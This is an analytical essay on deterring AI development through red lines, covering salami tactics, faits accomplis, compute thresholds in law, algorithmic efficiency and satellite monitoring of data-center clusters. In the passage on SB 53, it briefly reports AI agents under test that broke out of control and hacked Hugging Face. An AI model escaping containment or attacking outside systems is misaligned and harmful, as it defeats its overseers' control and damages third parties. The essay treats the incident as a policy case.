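The longer of Maass's two case studies covers the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to stir up revolt in West Florida, and when rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge, he annexed the district. Two years later 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves Patriots, seized Amelia Island. Madison disowned the agent who had organized them, but told Georgia's governor not to make the Patriots give the territory back. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson,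 supposedly exceeding his orders, captured every remaining Spanish fort but one. Spain was facing revolts across its American empire and could not take on another war, so in 1819 it signed a treaty ceding Florida.

A challenger may go ahead even when it expects punishment, if the prize is large and the other side probably can't take it back. Maass explains Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea this way. Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions, though perhaps milder ones than followed. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, and Russia still held Crimea. Sanctions alone may not be enough to protect a red line on AI, since a government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance may value it far more than Russia valued Crimea.

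Maass chose both cases because they fit the model's setting, and both challengers kept what they took, so we can't use the study to estimate how often salami tactics fail. They do sometimes fail. Schelling thought the Soviets had long used them in Cuba before the 1962 missile crisis, apparently without realizing that American patience had a limit.

### Advancing around the line

A challenger can also leave the line intact and go around it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates the options with an armed criminal who meets a man holding a wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). Altman defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that one side imposes without permission, hoping that the other will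 relent instead of escalating. Salami tactics are a series of faits accomplis.

A fait accompli doesn't require a believable threat, which may be why it is so common. By Altman's count, states had seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war. Altman also found, as cited by Maass, that for every piece of territory a state has won with threats since the First World War, states have taken about nine by fait accompli.

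Altman's explanation is that states are reluctant to be the first to use force. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* summarizes the theory that challengers treat the use of force as a red line and look for gains that don't cross it. They can seize the disputed object outright, or create a situation that the other side finds hard to endure. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. The United States and Britain flew in supplies. The Soviets then had to choose between shooting down the planes and letting them supply the city, and they lifted the blockade the following May.

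Small steps work only against an opponent that hesitates to use force. South Asian Voices cites the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani troops slipped across the line dividing Kashmir and occupied positions on the Indian side. India attacked as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan had to give up its gains. Altman thinks a miscalculated grab by Russia or China is probably the most likely path to war with either.

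A limit on the size of training runs would encourage similar maneuvers. For example, a challenger could build its models in stages and truthfully say that each run had stayed within the limit.

### Small steps toward automated research

MIRI expects the speedup that the best models give AI researchers to rise smoothly toward the red line that Hendrycks suggested, which is AI research with no people involved. The approach would be gradual even though such research sounds different in kind from what came before. Suppose each new model makes research 10 percent faster than the previous model did. After 17 models, research is about five times as fast as at the start. The seventeenth model only raises the speedup from 4.6 to 5.1, however, so its developer can fairly call it an ordinary successor to the sixteenth. A foreign intelligence service whose estimate could be off by three models either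 way couldn't tell a speedup of 3.8 from one of 6.7.

OpenAI has tried to set a stopping point for its own gradual progress. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, it would halt development if AI caused a generation's worth of improvement to take one-fifth as long as in 2024, and if this pace lasted several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also trigger the halt, which would last until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), argues that this is too late. Six months at five times the old pace amounts to two and a half years of progress, and the post estimates that about three years' worth could accumulate before the halt. It also objects that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months."

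A government that borrowed this wording from a company's promise to stop itself, and used it to threaten a foreign state, would have the same trouble. It would tolerate speedups of two, three and four times. When the speedup reached five, the two governments could argue for months about whether it had lasted long enough to count.

A developer can get closer to automated research without aiming for it. MIRI notes that a model built to lead at programming will probably also bring new abilities in AI research, and that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. Developers can also improve a model after training, so they can move closer to automated research without starting a training run that anyone could observe.

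All five of Maass's conditions seem to hold here. An attack on the data centers of a nuclear-armed rival could be extremely dangerous. The rival's progress would be hard to reverse, because copies of a model and the knowledge of how to build it can survive the loss of a data center. The steps require little of the state, since companies take them for profit. The rival's government can describe each step as ordinary business, often truthfully, whereas Madison had to pretend that the Patriots were acting on their own. Each model that is good at research also makes the next one easier to build.

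The worked model also leaves out the fact that neither side knows how many steps there are. A deterrer can't calculate its last good opportunity to act if the challenger could be at step 5 or step 15. But many of the steps may not be part of a strategic plan. A government whose companies are competing for customers might be more willing to discuss a stopping point than one that set out to wear the line away.

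### Remedies in theory

One remedy is to draw a conspicuous line where nobody can cross it by only a little. In the worked model, responding means a loss of 30, which a single step never justifies. But if the challenger had to take seven steps at once, those steps would cause a loss of 35, which would justify responding.

According to Slantchev, the American troops in Cold War Europe were too few to win a land war, but the Soviets could not get past them without a large attack, which would leave no doubt about their intentions. Slantchev compares the troops to plate glass, which an intruder has to shatter to get through. They also served as a trip-wire for an American response, because the United States was unlikely to accept the deaths of tens of thousands of its citizens calmly, however little it cared about Europe itself.

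Altman thinks trip-wires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, and calls a clear declaration "no panacea." Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can simply ignore a declared red line, though they don't advise governments to give up red lines altogether. Trip-wires are risky too, because putting troops on disputed ground can be a provocation or even a fait accompli. Maass has less confidence in trip-wires because they still depend on someone's will to intervene later, and prefers forces that could defeat the grab or at least slow it down. For a line on AI, the closest equivalent to a trip-wire might be inspectors stationed at a data center. They couldn't stop a forbidden project, but a government that expelled them would find it hard to pass that off as a small step.

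A deterrer can also prepare a response that is worth using against a single step. In the worked model, a response that loses the deterrer 4 but prevents a loss of 5 is worth using every time, from the first step to the twentieth. If the response works by punishment, the challenger must also lose more from it than it gains from the step. In an example from Schelling, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy in June 1945 and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Instead of trying to remove them, President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. This worked partly because the French depended completely on those supplies, and few deterrers have that much leverage over a rival. Maass recommends preparing a variety of such responses, including economic and cyber measures and retaliation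 against unrelated interests.

Even when responding would do the deterrer little harm, someone has to decide whether to respond to each step, and each time they may be tempted to wait. The deterrer can try to remove that decision by making the response automatic. Slantchev's extreme example is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off by itself after a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. Such a threat is perfectly credible if the other side knows about it. But a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to an innocent event, and nobody will be able to call off the response. If a monitoring system wrongly reports a crossing in 5 percent of its checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64 percent.

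A leader can instead delegate the decision to someone less tempted to back down. During the Cold War, some people seriously proposed giving West German forces direct control of nuclear weapons, on the theory that they would hesitate less than the Americans to use them against an invasion. But, as Slantchev points out, a rival may not believe the leader has really given up control.

Schelling suggests another substitute for a reliable trip-wire: an occasional booby trap, meaning a reputation for sometimes reacting when there was no need to. If a deterrer responded to one step in ten at random, a challenger would have only a 12 percent chance of completing all 20 steps without a response. But each time a step was selected for a response, the deterrer would still lose 30 by responding to a step that harmed it by only 5, so it might well decide not to respond.

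Automatic responses are more practical when they are mild. Slantchev notes that many countries have procedures for automatically imposing import duties when another country subsidizes its exports. Unlike a strike on a data center, a duty charged by mistake can be refunded.

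## A line at a total of training compute

Governments already use thresholds of total training compute to decide which AI developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This is a milder purpose than deterrence, but anyone setting a red line for deterrence would probably adopt one of them.

### The totals in law and in proposals

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws the line at a total of 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, draw it at 10^26. So did the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule that the Trump administration dropped within months (described in Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The strictest line is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025.

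| Law or proposal | Total, in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators presume "systemic risk"; the developer must notify them, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties |
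| AI Diffusion Framework (dropped) | 10^26 | The model becomes a "controlled model," which the developer may need a license to export |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | Nobody may carry out the training run |

California's definition is on the California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The definition counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't get under the line by switching to another kind of arithmetic. It also adds later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) to the original run. The figure for fines is from the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives New York's total as 10^26 too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American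 Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups these two laws with a third from Illinois and describes all three as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

MIRI's draft also sets limits below its main one. A developer would have to declare any run above 10^22 FLOP and accept monitoring, and could use no more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes the accompanying measures, under which states would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers, track the production of AI chips, restrict some research, and check on one another.

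### The nearest thing to a focal point

Laws can give 10^26 some of the prominence that it doesn't get from being a round number. If two governments needed a number and couldn't negotiate one, each might expect the other to think of a total that already appears in statutes and newspaper stories. California's law encourages convergence by directing the state officials who review the definition each year to consider the thresholds in international standards and to match any federal definition that suits the law's purpose.

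The laws give two numbers, however, and neither comes from China. Beijing has no obvious reason to treat a Californian reporting rule as a limit on its own conduct. People have learned to expect a filing requirement at 10^26, and an American deterrer would also have to explain why nobody treated xAI's Grok-3 as a provocation when it apparently passed that threshold.

A threshold for total training compute works much better for a filing requirement than for a threat of force. With a filing requirement, the developer counts its own operations and breaks the law if it lies, whereas a deterrer has to estimate the total from abroad while the challenger tries to hide it. Errors are also more dangerous when force is involved, because an unnecessary report wastes some staff time but unnecessarily bombing a data center may start a war. The threat of force also creates a stronger incentive to evade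 the threshold. A company is unlikely to redesign an expensive training run to avoid a $1 million fine, but avoiding an airstrike would justify a great deal of engineering to keep the total just under the line, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or to make it appear that low.

Legislators can also fix their mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's government decided the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, which is separate from the compute total. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the state should have kept an earlier and broader bill, and the Legislature can still change the law. When a deterrer moves a misplaced red line, however, its rival may see the change as a retreat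 or a new demand.

The 10^26 line was chosen for paperwork requirements, but it may later be used for more demanding ones. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. Adding requirements above the line gives developers more reason to stay below it.

### A compute total and the four tests

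A compute total is arbitrary, and it is less precise than it looks, though precision is its main attraction. California's definition settles some questions that a number alone leaves open, such as whether reinforcement learning counts, but it doesn't settle all of them. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to have an old model write practice problems, and 6 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if writing the problems counts as training and 6 × 10^25 if it doesn't. Two governments could disagree about this in good faith, and they would have to settle it before anyone could claim a violation.

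The total is also hard to verify. Satellite images can show a data center, but not how many operations a company used on one model. California's definition so far depends on the developer's own records. Its legislators evidently saw the problem, because they told reviewers to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer."

The most serious weakness is that the line misses some of the ways developers can make a model more capable. A developer can split a project into several runs, or let a finished model use more computing each time it answers a question. Barnett notes that the second method might make a model dangerous without any further training, although it could still require large clusters that inspectors were already watching. Most importantly, developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of training.

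### Frontier models under 10^26

Evidence that this had already happened appeared on December 4, 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the leading American AI developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

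The figure includes reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, published it the same day and clarified that it covers the training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's count therefore resembles California's, and most of the year's Claude models probably fall below California's line. (The match is not certain, since the law also counts the training of any earlier model that a developer modifies.)

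In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods have since cut the requirement by about a factor of three. A developer would then still need about 10^26 to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successors. If Nesov is right, a line at 10^26 still just barely covers the very best models.

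Kaplan expects the line to catch less in the future. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan predicts that a developer might stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit its own pace. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies also use it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, and a limit on each model's total would leave much of this unrestricted.

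Anthropic didn't name the models below the line or give their totals, so outsiders can't check the claim. But the company doesn't obviously gain by making it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has been urging governments since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under regulation.

### How efficiency empties a fixed line

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute buys. If it improves by the same factor every year, then

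compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^t

Training a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for 29 days. The last column below shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
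| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 28 |

At the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls to the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP in about 25 months. It takes 15 months at the middle rate and less than seven at the fastest.

Better training methods also help a challenger that obeys the line. If they improve efficiency by a factor of 6 each year, then in two years a run of exactly 10^26 operations will produce what would take 3.6 × 10^27 today. A fixed total slows the challenger, which can't add computing on top of better methods, but doesn't cap its ability.

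Barnett cites a range of factors from 3 to 60. The low end fits a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The factor of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), which combined the results of many tests into a single scale to compare models that had not been evaluated on the same test. The factor of 60 is the upper end of a 2025 estimate by Scher of how much less compute later models needed to match the capabilities of earlier ones.

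These estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming while hardly improving its text prediction, so an estimate based on text prediction misses the gain. The estimates also differ because matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its abilities. A developer that is catching up knows that the goal is possible, can read about methods that worked, and can train on the stronger model's answers.

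Which rate a deterrer should use therefore depends on what it wants to prevent. If it wants to stop anyone from building the first model of some dangerous kind, the rate of progress at the frontier matters more. Once one country has such a model, the catch-up rate applies to everyone else, and a line that seemed safe could be useless within a year.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training runs, and will be higher if researchers compare large runs than if they compare small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

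This gives some reason to doubt the bottom row of the table. To train today's 10^26-operation model with 2.8 × 10^22 operations, a developer would need improvements that still work in a run less than a thousandth of the size, and many of the best ones may not. The fastest rate might hold for a year and then fall as the runs shrink.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that efficiency may instead be improving faster than estimated. Outside researchers have to guess how much compute the leading companies used. If they overestimated it by more for recent models than for older ones, they have underestimated progress. I would not trust any of the three rates to within a factor of two, and the difference between them matters. Depending on the rate, a challenger two years from now could need thousands of chips or few enough to fit in one room.

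More efficient training lets dangerous models stay under a fixed line, and growth in computing pushes ordinary models over it. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 expert report for California said that a fixed threshold can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones. A regulator concerned about that burden will want to raise the line, while a deterrer worried about the risky models will want to lower it.

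### Using compute as a first filter

Many supporters of compute thresholds never meant them to separate safe models from dangerous ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to find models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model was above the line would notify the regulator, and the developer's other obligations would then depend on tests of the model. The paper also recommends updating the threshold and combining it with other measures.

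Using a compute total to trigger testing works well for a regulator that can order a company to hand over its model. A deterrer can't do that, but it could use the total to trigger an inspection and threaten to act if the challenger refused to let inspectors in. Refusal is a much better red line than a number because a government either admits the inspectors or doesn't, and everyone can see which. But the challenger would have to accept inspections in the first place, and the two sides would still need to agree on what the inspectors could forbid.

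A filter should also err on the side of catching harmless models, which only delays their developers, because a dangerous model below the threshold would not be inspected. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a filter at 10^26 already misses models near the frontier, so a deterrer would have to set it much lower and inspect many more projects.

### Lowering the line

Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal already included a ceiling that would come down as algorithms improved. It is hard to decide how fast to lower it. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today, and a deterrer starts its line there and lowers it by a factor of 6 each year. After two years the line is at 2.8 × 10^24. If efficiency has improved by a factor of 3 a year, the dangerous model still needs 1.1 × 10^25, and the line is four times stricter than necessary. If the true factor is 60, a challenger can build the model with 1 percent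 of the compute the line allows.

A lower starting limit would remain effective for longer. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would leave a hundredfold margin below the dangerous model. That margin would last a little over four years at a factor of 3 a year, about two and a half years at 6, and 13 months at 60. But the limit would also forbid a great deal of ordinary work from the first day.

Governments could revise the line as evidence came in instead of fixing the rate in advance. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly. It would track results on a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model matched the previous best performance with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But the panel would be reacting to models that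 already existed, and it would need to know how much compute they had used.

How quickly the line can be revised depends on who has the authority to change it. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can change the EU's number without a full vote of the European Parliament. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology will send legislators recommendations once a year, starting by January 1, 2027. If efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, a one-year legislative delay makes the line six times too high.

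California's reviewers also have a different aim from a deterrer's. They try to keep the definition matched to frontier models as the frontier moves, so they might raise the threshold if the leading companies began training much larger models. A deterrer cares about a fixed level of danger and would have to keep lowering the threshold.

Every reduction makes the line less clear. Dividing by 6 each year turns 10^26 into 1.7 × 10^25 and then 2.8 × 10^24, numbers that nobody would pick independently. A deterrer could keep the numbers round by lowering the line tenfold about every 15 months, which matches that rate, and publishing the dates in advance. Both sides would then know the limit on any given day, but the line would be up to ten times too loose just before each drop.

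Lowering the limit also requires compellence, because any company already training above the new limit would have to stop. The deterrer could exempt runs already under way, but companies would then rush to start large ones before each deadline. Lowering the limit also cannot undo the training of existing models.

The line also cannot be lowered indefinitely. Barnett observes that as dangerous training requires less compute, it becomes possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

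### Limiting research

The remaining option is to slow improvements in efficiency so that a deterrer could keep its number fixed and easy to remember. Barnett thinks any restraint that had to last more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. These would apply to work that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to train a model across separate clusters, and would leave narrower work alone if possible.

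Inspectors might track researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret program unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centers may also keep them out of classified research. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

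A limit on research would therefore protect the clear line on total training compute by adding a second line that is unclear. Like a ban on nuclear weapons design, the limit would be very hard to verify. Ordinary engineering also improves efficiency, since every company wants cheaper training, and a deterrer could hardly threaten force over a foreign engineer's discovery of a better way to arrange data.

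The compute limit itself may help a little. If many improvements help only in large runs, as Davidson describes, developers confined to small runs will have trouble discovering them. The limit won't help against improvements that are already published. Plan A, a proposed international regime, would also require developers to share new algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that, given Anthropic's figures, smaller, unwatched clusters may become dangerous much sooner than the plan assumes. Another commenter concludes that a pause would still work but could not last as long.

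In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the computing used for research instead of the research itself. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and making AI more capable, and independent auditors would check the figures. A cap would hold capabilities research to a small share of the total. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Such a cap covers the experiments that a limit on each model's total leaves out, so better algorithms don't weaken it in the same way. But it requires auditors inside the company who can tell capabilities research from safety research, and because the cap is a share, a company could double its permitted research by doubling its data centers.

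## A line at the size of a computing cluster

A very large data center is much harder to hide than a company's training totals. The site stays in one place and can draw as much electricity as a city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove, usually with equipment on the roof or beside the building. Construction takes months or years, much of it in the open. A deterrer that can't tell how much training a rival has done may therefore prefer to limit the size of the rival's clusters.

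### The largest sites today

The largest AI data center operating in November 2026 was probably Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by xAI (now part of SpaceX), has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin is on course to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

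Epoch AI also measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates 1.1 million for that site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives about 81,000 for the Chinese company Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 170 megawatts of power. Colossus 2 therefore gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. If two countries accepted the same limit in megawatts, the one with better chips could do much more computing.

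By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

### From photographs to chips

Analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, permits or company announcements, then study satellite images of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The analysts count the cooling units, measure them, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. This shows how much heat the site can remove, and so roughly how much power its computers can use:

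power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other sources of heat

For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. A second formula gives the number of chips:

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and other equipment

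The analysts often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. They can check their estimates against power records. American operators normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and utilities sometimes disclose how much power they supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a substation at xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, that looked about the same size as one with a known capacity of 150 megawatts. The local utility's figures confirmed that it would supply about that much.

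Horinger shows what analysts can learn in a country that publishes less. Epoch AI dated the start of land clearing there to October 2023. In June 2025 its analysts judged that the first building was running, partly because colored streaks in the image showed that the cooling fans were turning. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above that building's cooling towers, but not above those of a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked in front.

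Images can also contradict what companies say. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane showed 35.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. Its estimates of a model's training compute are much less certain. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, its analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's database covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing, and sites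 below 100 megawatts are especially easy to miss.

These methods also work better for watching a known site than for finding a secret one. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too ordinary to identify from images alone. Huawei's largest, in Guizhou province, resembles a European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). That site is publicly known, but a government could use a misleading exterior to hide a secret one. The heat would be harder to disguise. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images at resolutions as fine as 3.5 meters per pixel, enough to show hot roofs and cooling equipment.

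### Cluster size and the four tests

A limit on cluster size is the easiest to verify, as long as the limit is high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft that bans training above 10^24 FLOP. They consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

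The number is arbitrary, since nothing special happens when a company installs its 100,000th chip. But sites tend to grow in large steps. Horinger went from about 19,000 H100-equivalents to 41,000 and then 81,000 as new buildings opened, so a site like it would probably overshoot a limit by thousands of chips. That makes salami tactics harder, but a company can still fill a finished building one rack at a time. About 76 percent of the racks around Horinger are reportedly in use, and a satellite image can't show which ones are empty.

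Precision is a bigger problem, because governments would have to agree on what counts as one cluster. Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips are networked to work together. Suppose the limit is 100,000 chips and a challenger puts 60,000 in each of two halls eight kilometers apart. The challenger has crossed the line by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, but under Scher and colleagues' definition that could depend on a cable between the halls, which satellites can't see.

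A challenger can also advance without crossing the line by running a permitted cluster for longer, training one model across several permitted clusters, or waiting for better algorithms.

### What the size of a site doesn't show

The main weakness of this line is that a cluster's size doesn't show what it is used for. The five developers with the most computing are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was about 10 to 15 percent, which covered training, research and answering customers' questions.

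Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumes that half of their share went to their leading AI divisions. Much of the rest served Google's cloud customers or ran the software that selects the ads and posts people see. The software behind an Instagram feed is a large model with the same basic design as a chatbot. These estimates are more tentative than most of Epoch AI's data, but they show that a large hall of AI chips may have nothing to do with building the most advanced models.

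The use of a site can also change without any change to the building. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. By August, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, were all using Colossus 2. In China, a site at Ulanqab has about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, only as a possible owner and user.

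A deterrer that draws its line at size therefore has to threaten any site over the line, whatever its operator is doing there. It has to justify the threat by what the operator could do with the site at short notice.

### Breakout time

For a challenger that already has a cluster, the breakout time is at least as long as the forbidden training run. This table uses the same formula and assumptions as before, 10^15 operations per second for each chip and 40 percent utilization. The first case is a dangerous model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and the next two assume that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold, then sixfold again.

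| Chips | 10^26 FLOP | Efficiency up 6 times | Up 36 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 4.8 days | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 16 months | 80 days |

Suppose, for illustration, that a deterrer needs 90 days to detect the run, decide what to do and act. The largest cluster it can tolerate is then about 32,000 chips. One sixfold gain in efficiency lowers that limit to about 5,400 chips, and a second lowers it to about 900. If efficiency rises sixfold every year, the limit drops below 10,000 chips in about eight months and below 1,000 in just under two years. By then intelligence services may no longer be able to find every cluster that matters.

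The answer also depends on the challenger's number format and how fully it uses its chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and shorter numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in only 117 days, and the deterrer could tolerate a cluster of about 13,000 chips instead of 32,000.

A challenger that has to build the cluster first gives much more warning. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to operation at 18 to 30 months. The fastest well-known case is Colossus 1, which xAI built from scratch in 122 days (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2*). Even at that speed, a challenger would need about five months to build a 100,000-chip cluster and complete the 29-day run.

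It could shorten that time without crossing the line by putting up a building and leaving it empty. Epoch AI allows about three months for installing the servers in a finished building at Horinger. A country with several empty halls and a warehouse full of chips would be in a position like Iran's with its uranium enriched to 60 percent. A deterrer might therefore have to count a building's capacity instead of the chips installed in it.

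### A limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues propose barring anyone from keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could still own larger clusters, but only at declared sites open to inspectors.

The 16-chip limit comes partly from a breakout calculation. Under its faster assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the total at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, the total at which it bans training. Someone with a hidden cluster of this size could therefore do a small unreported run, but a forbidden one would be impractical. The limit would also rarely affect hobbyists, since very few people own that many chips and a few old game consoles would fall below it.

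Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16, rather than lower, because smaller clusters are harder to find. They expect even 16 to be challenging, but would consider lowering the limit to 8 if necessary. They also limit the memory of an unmonitored cluster to make it harder to train a model across many small ones.

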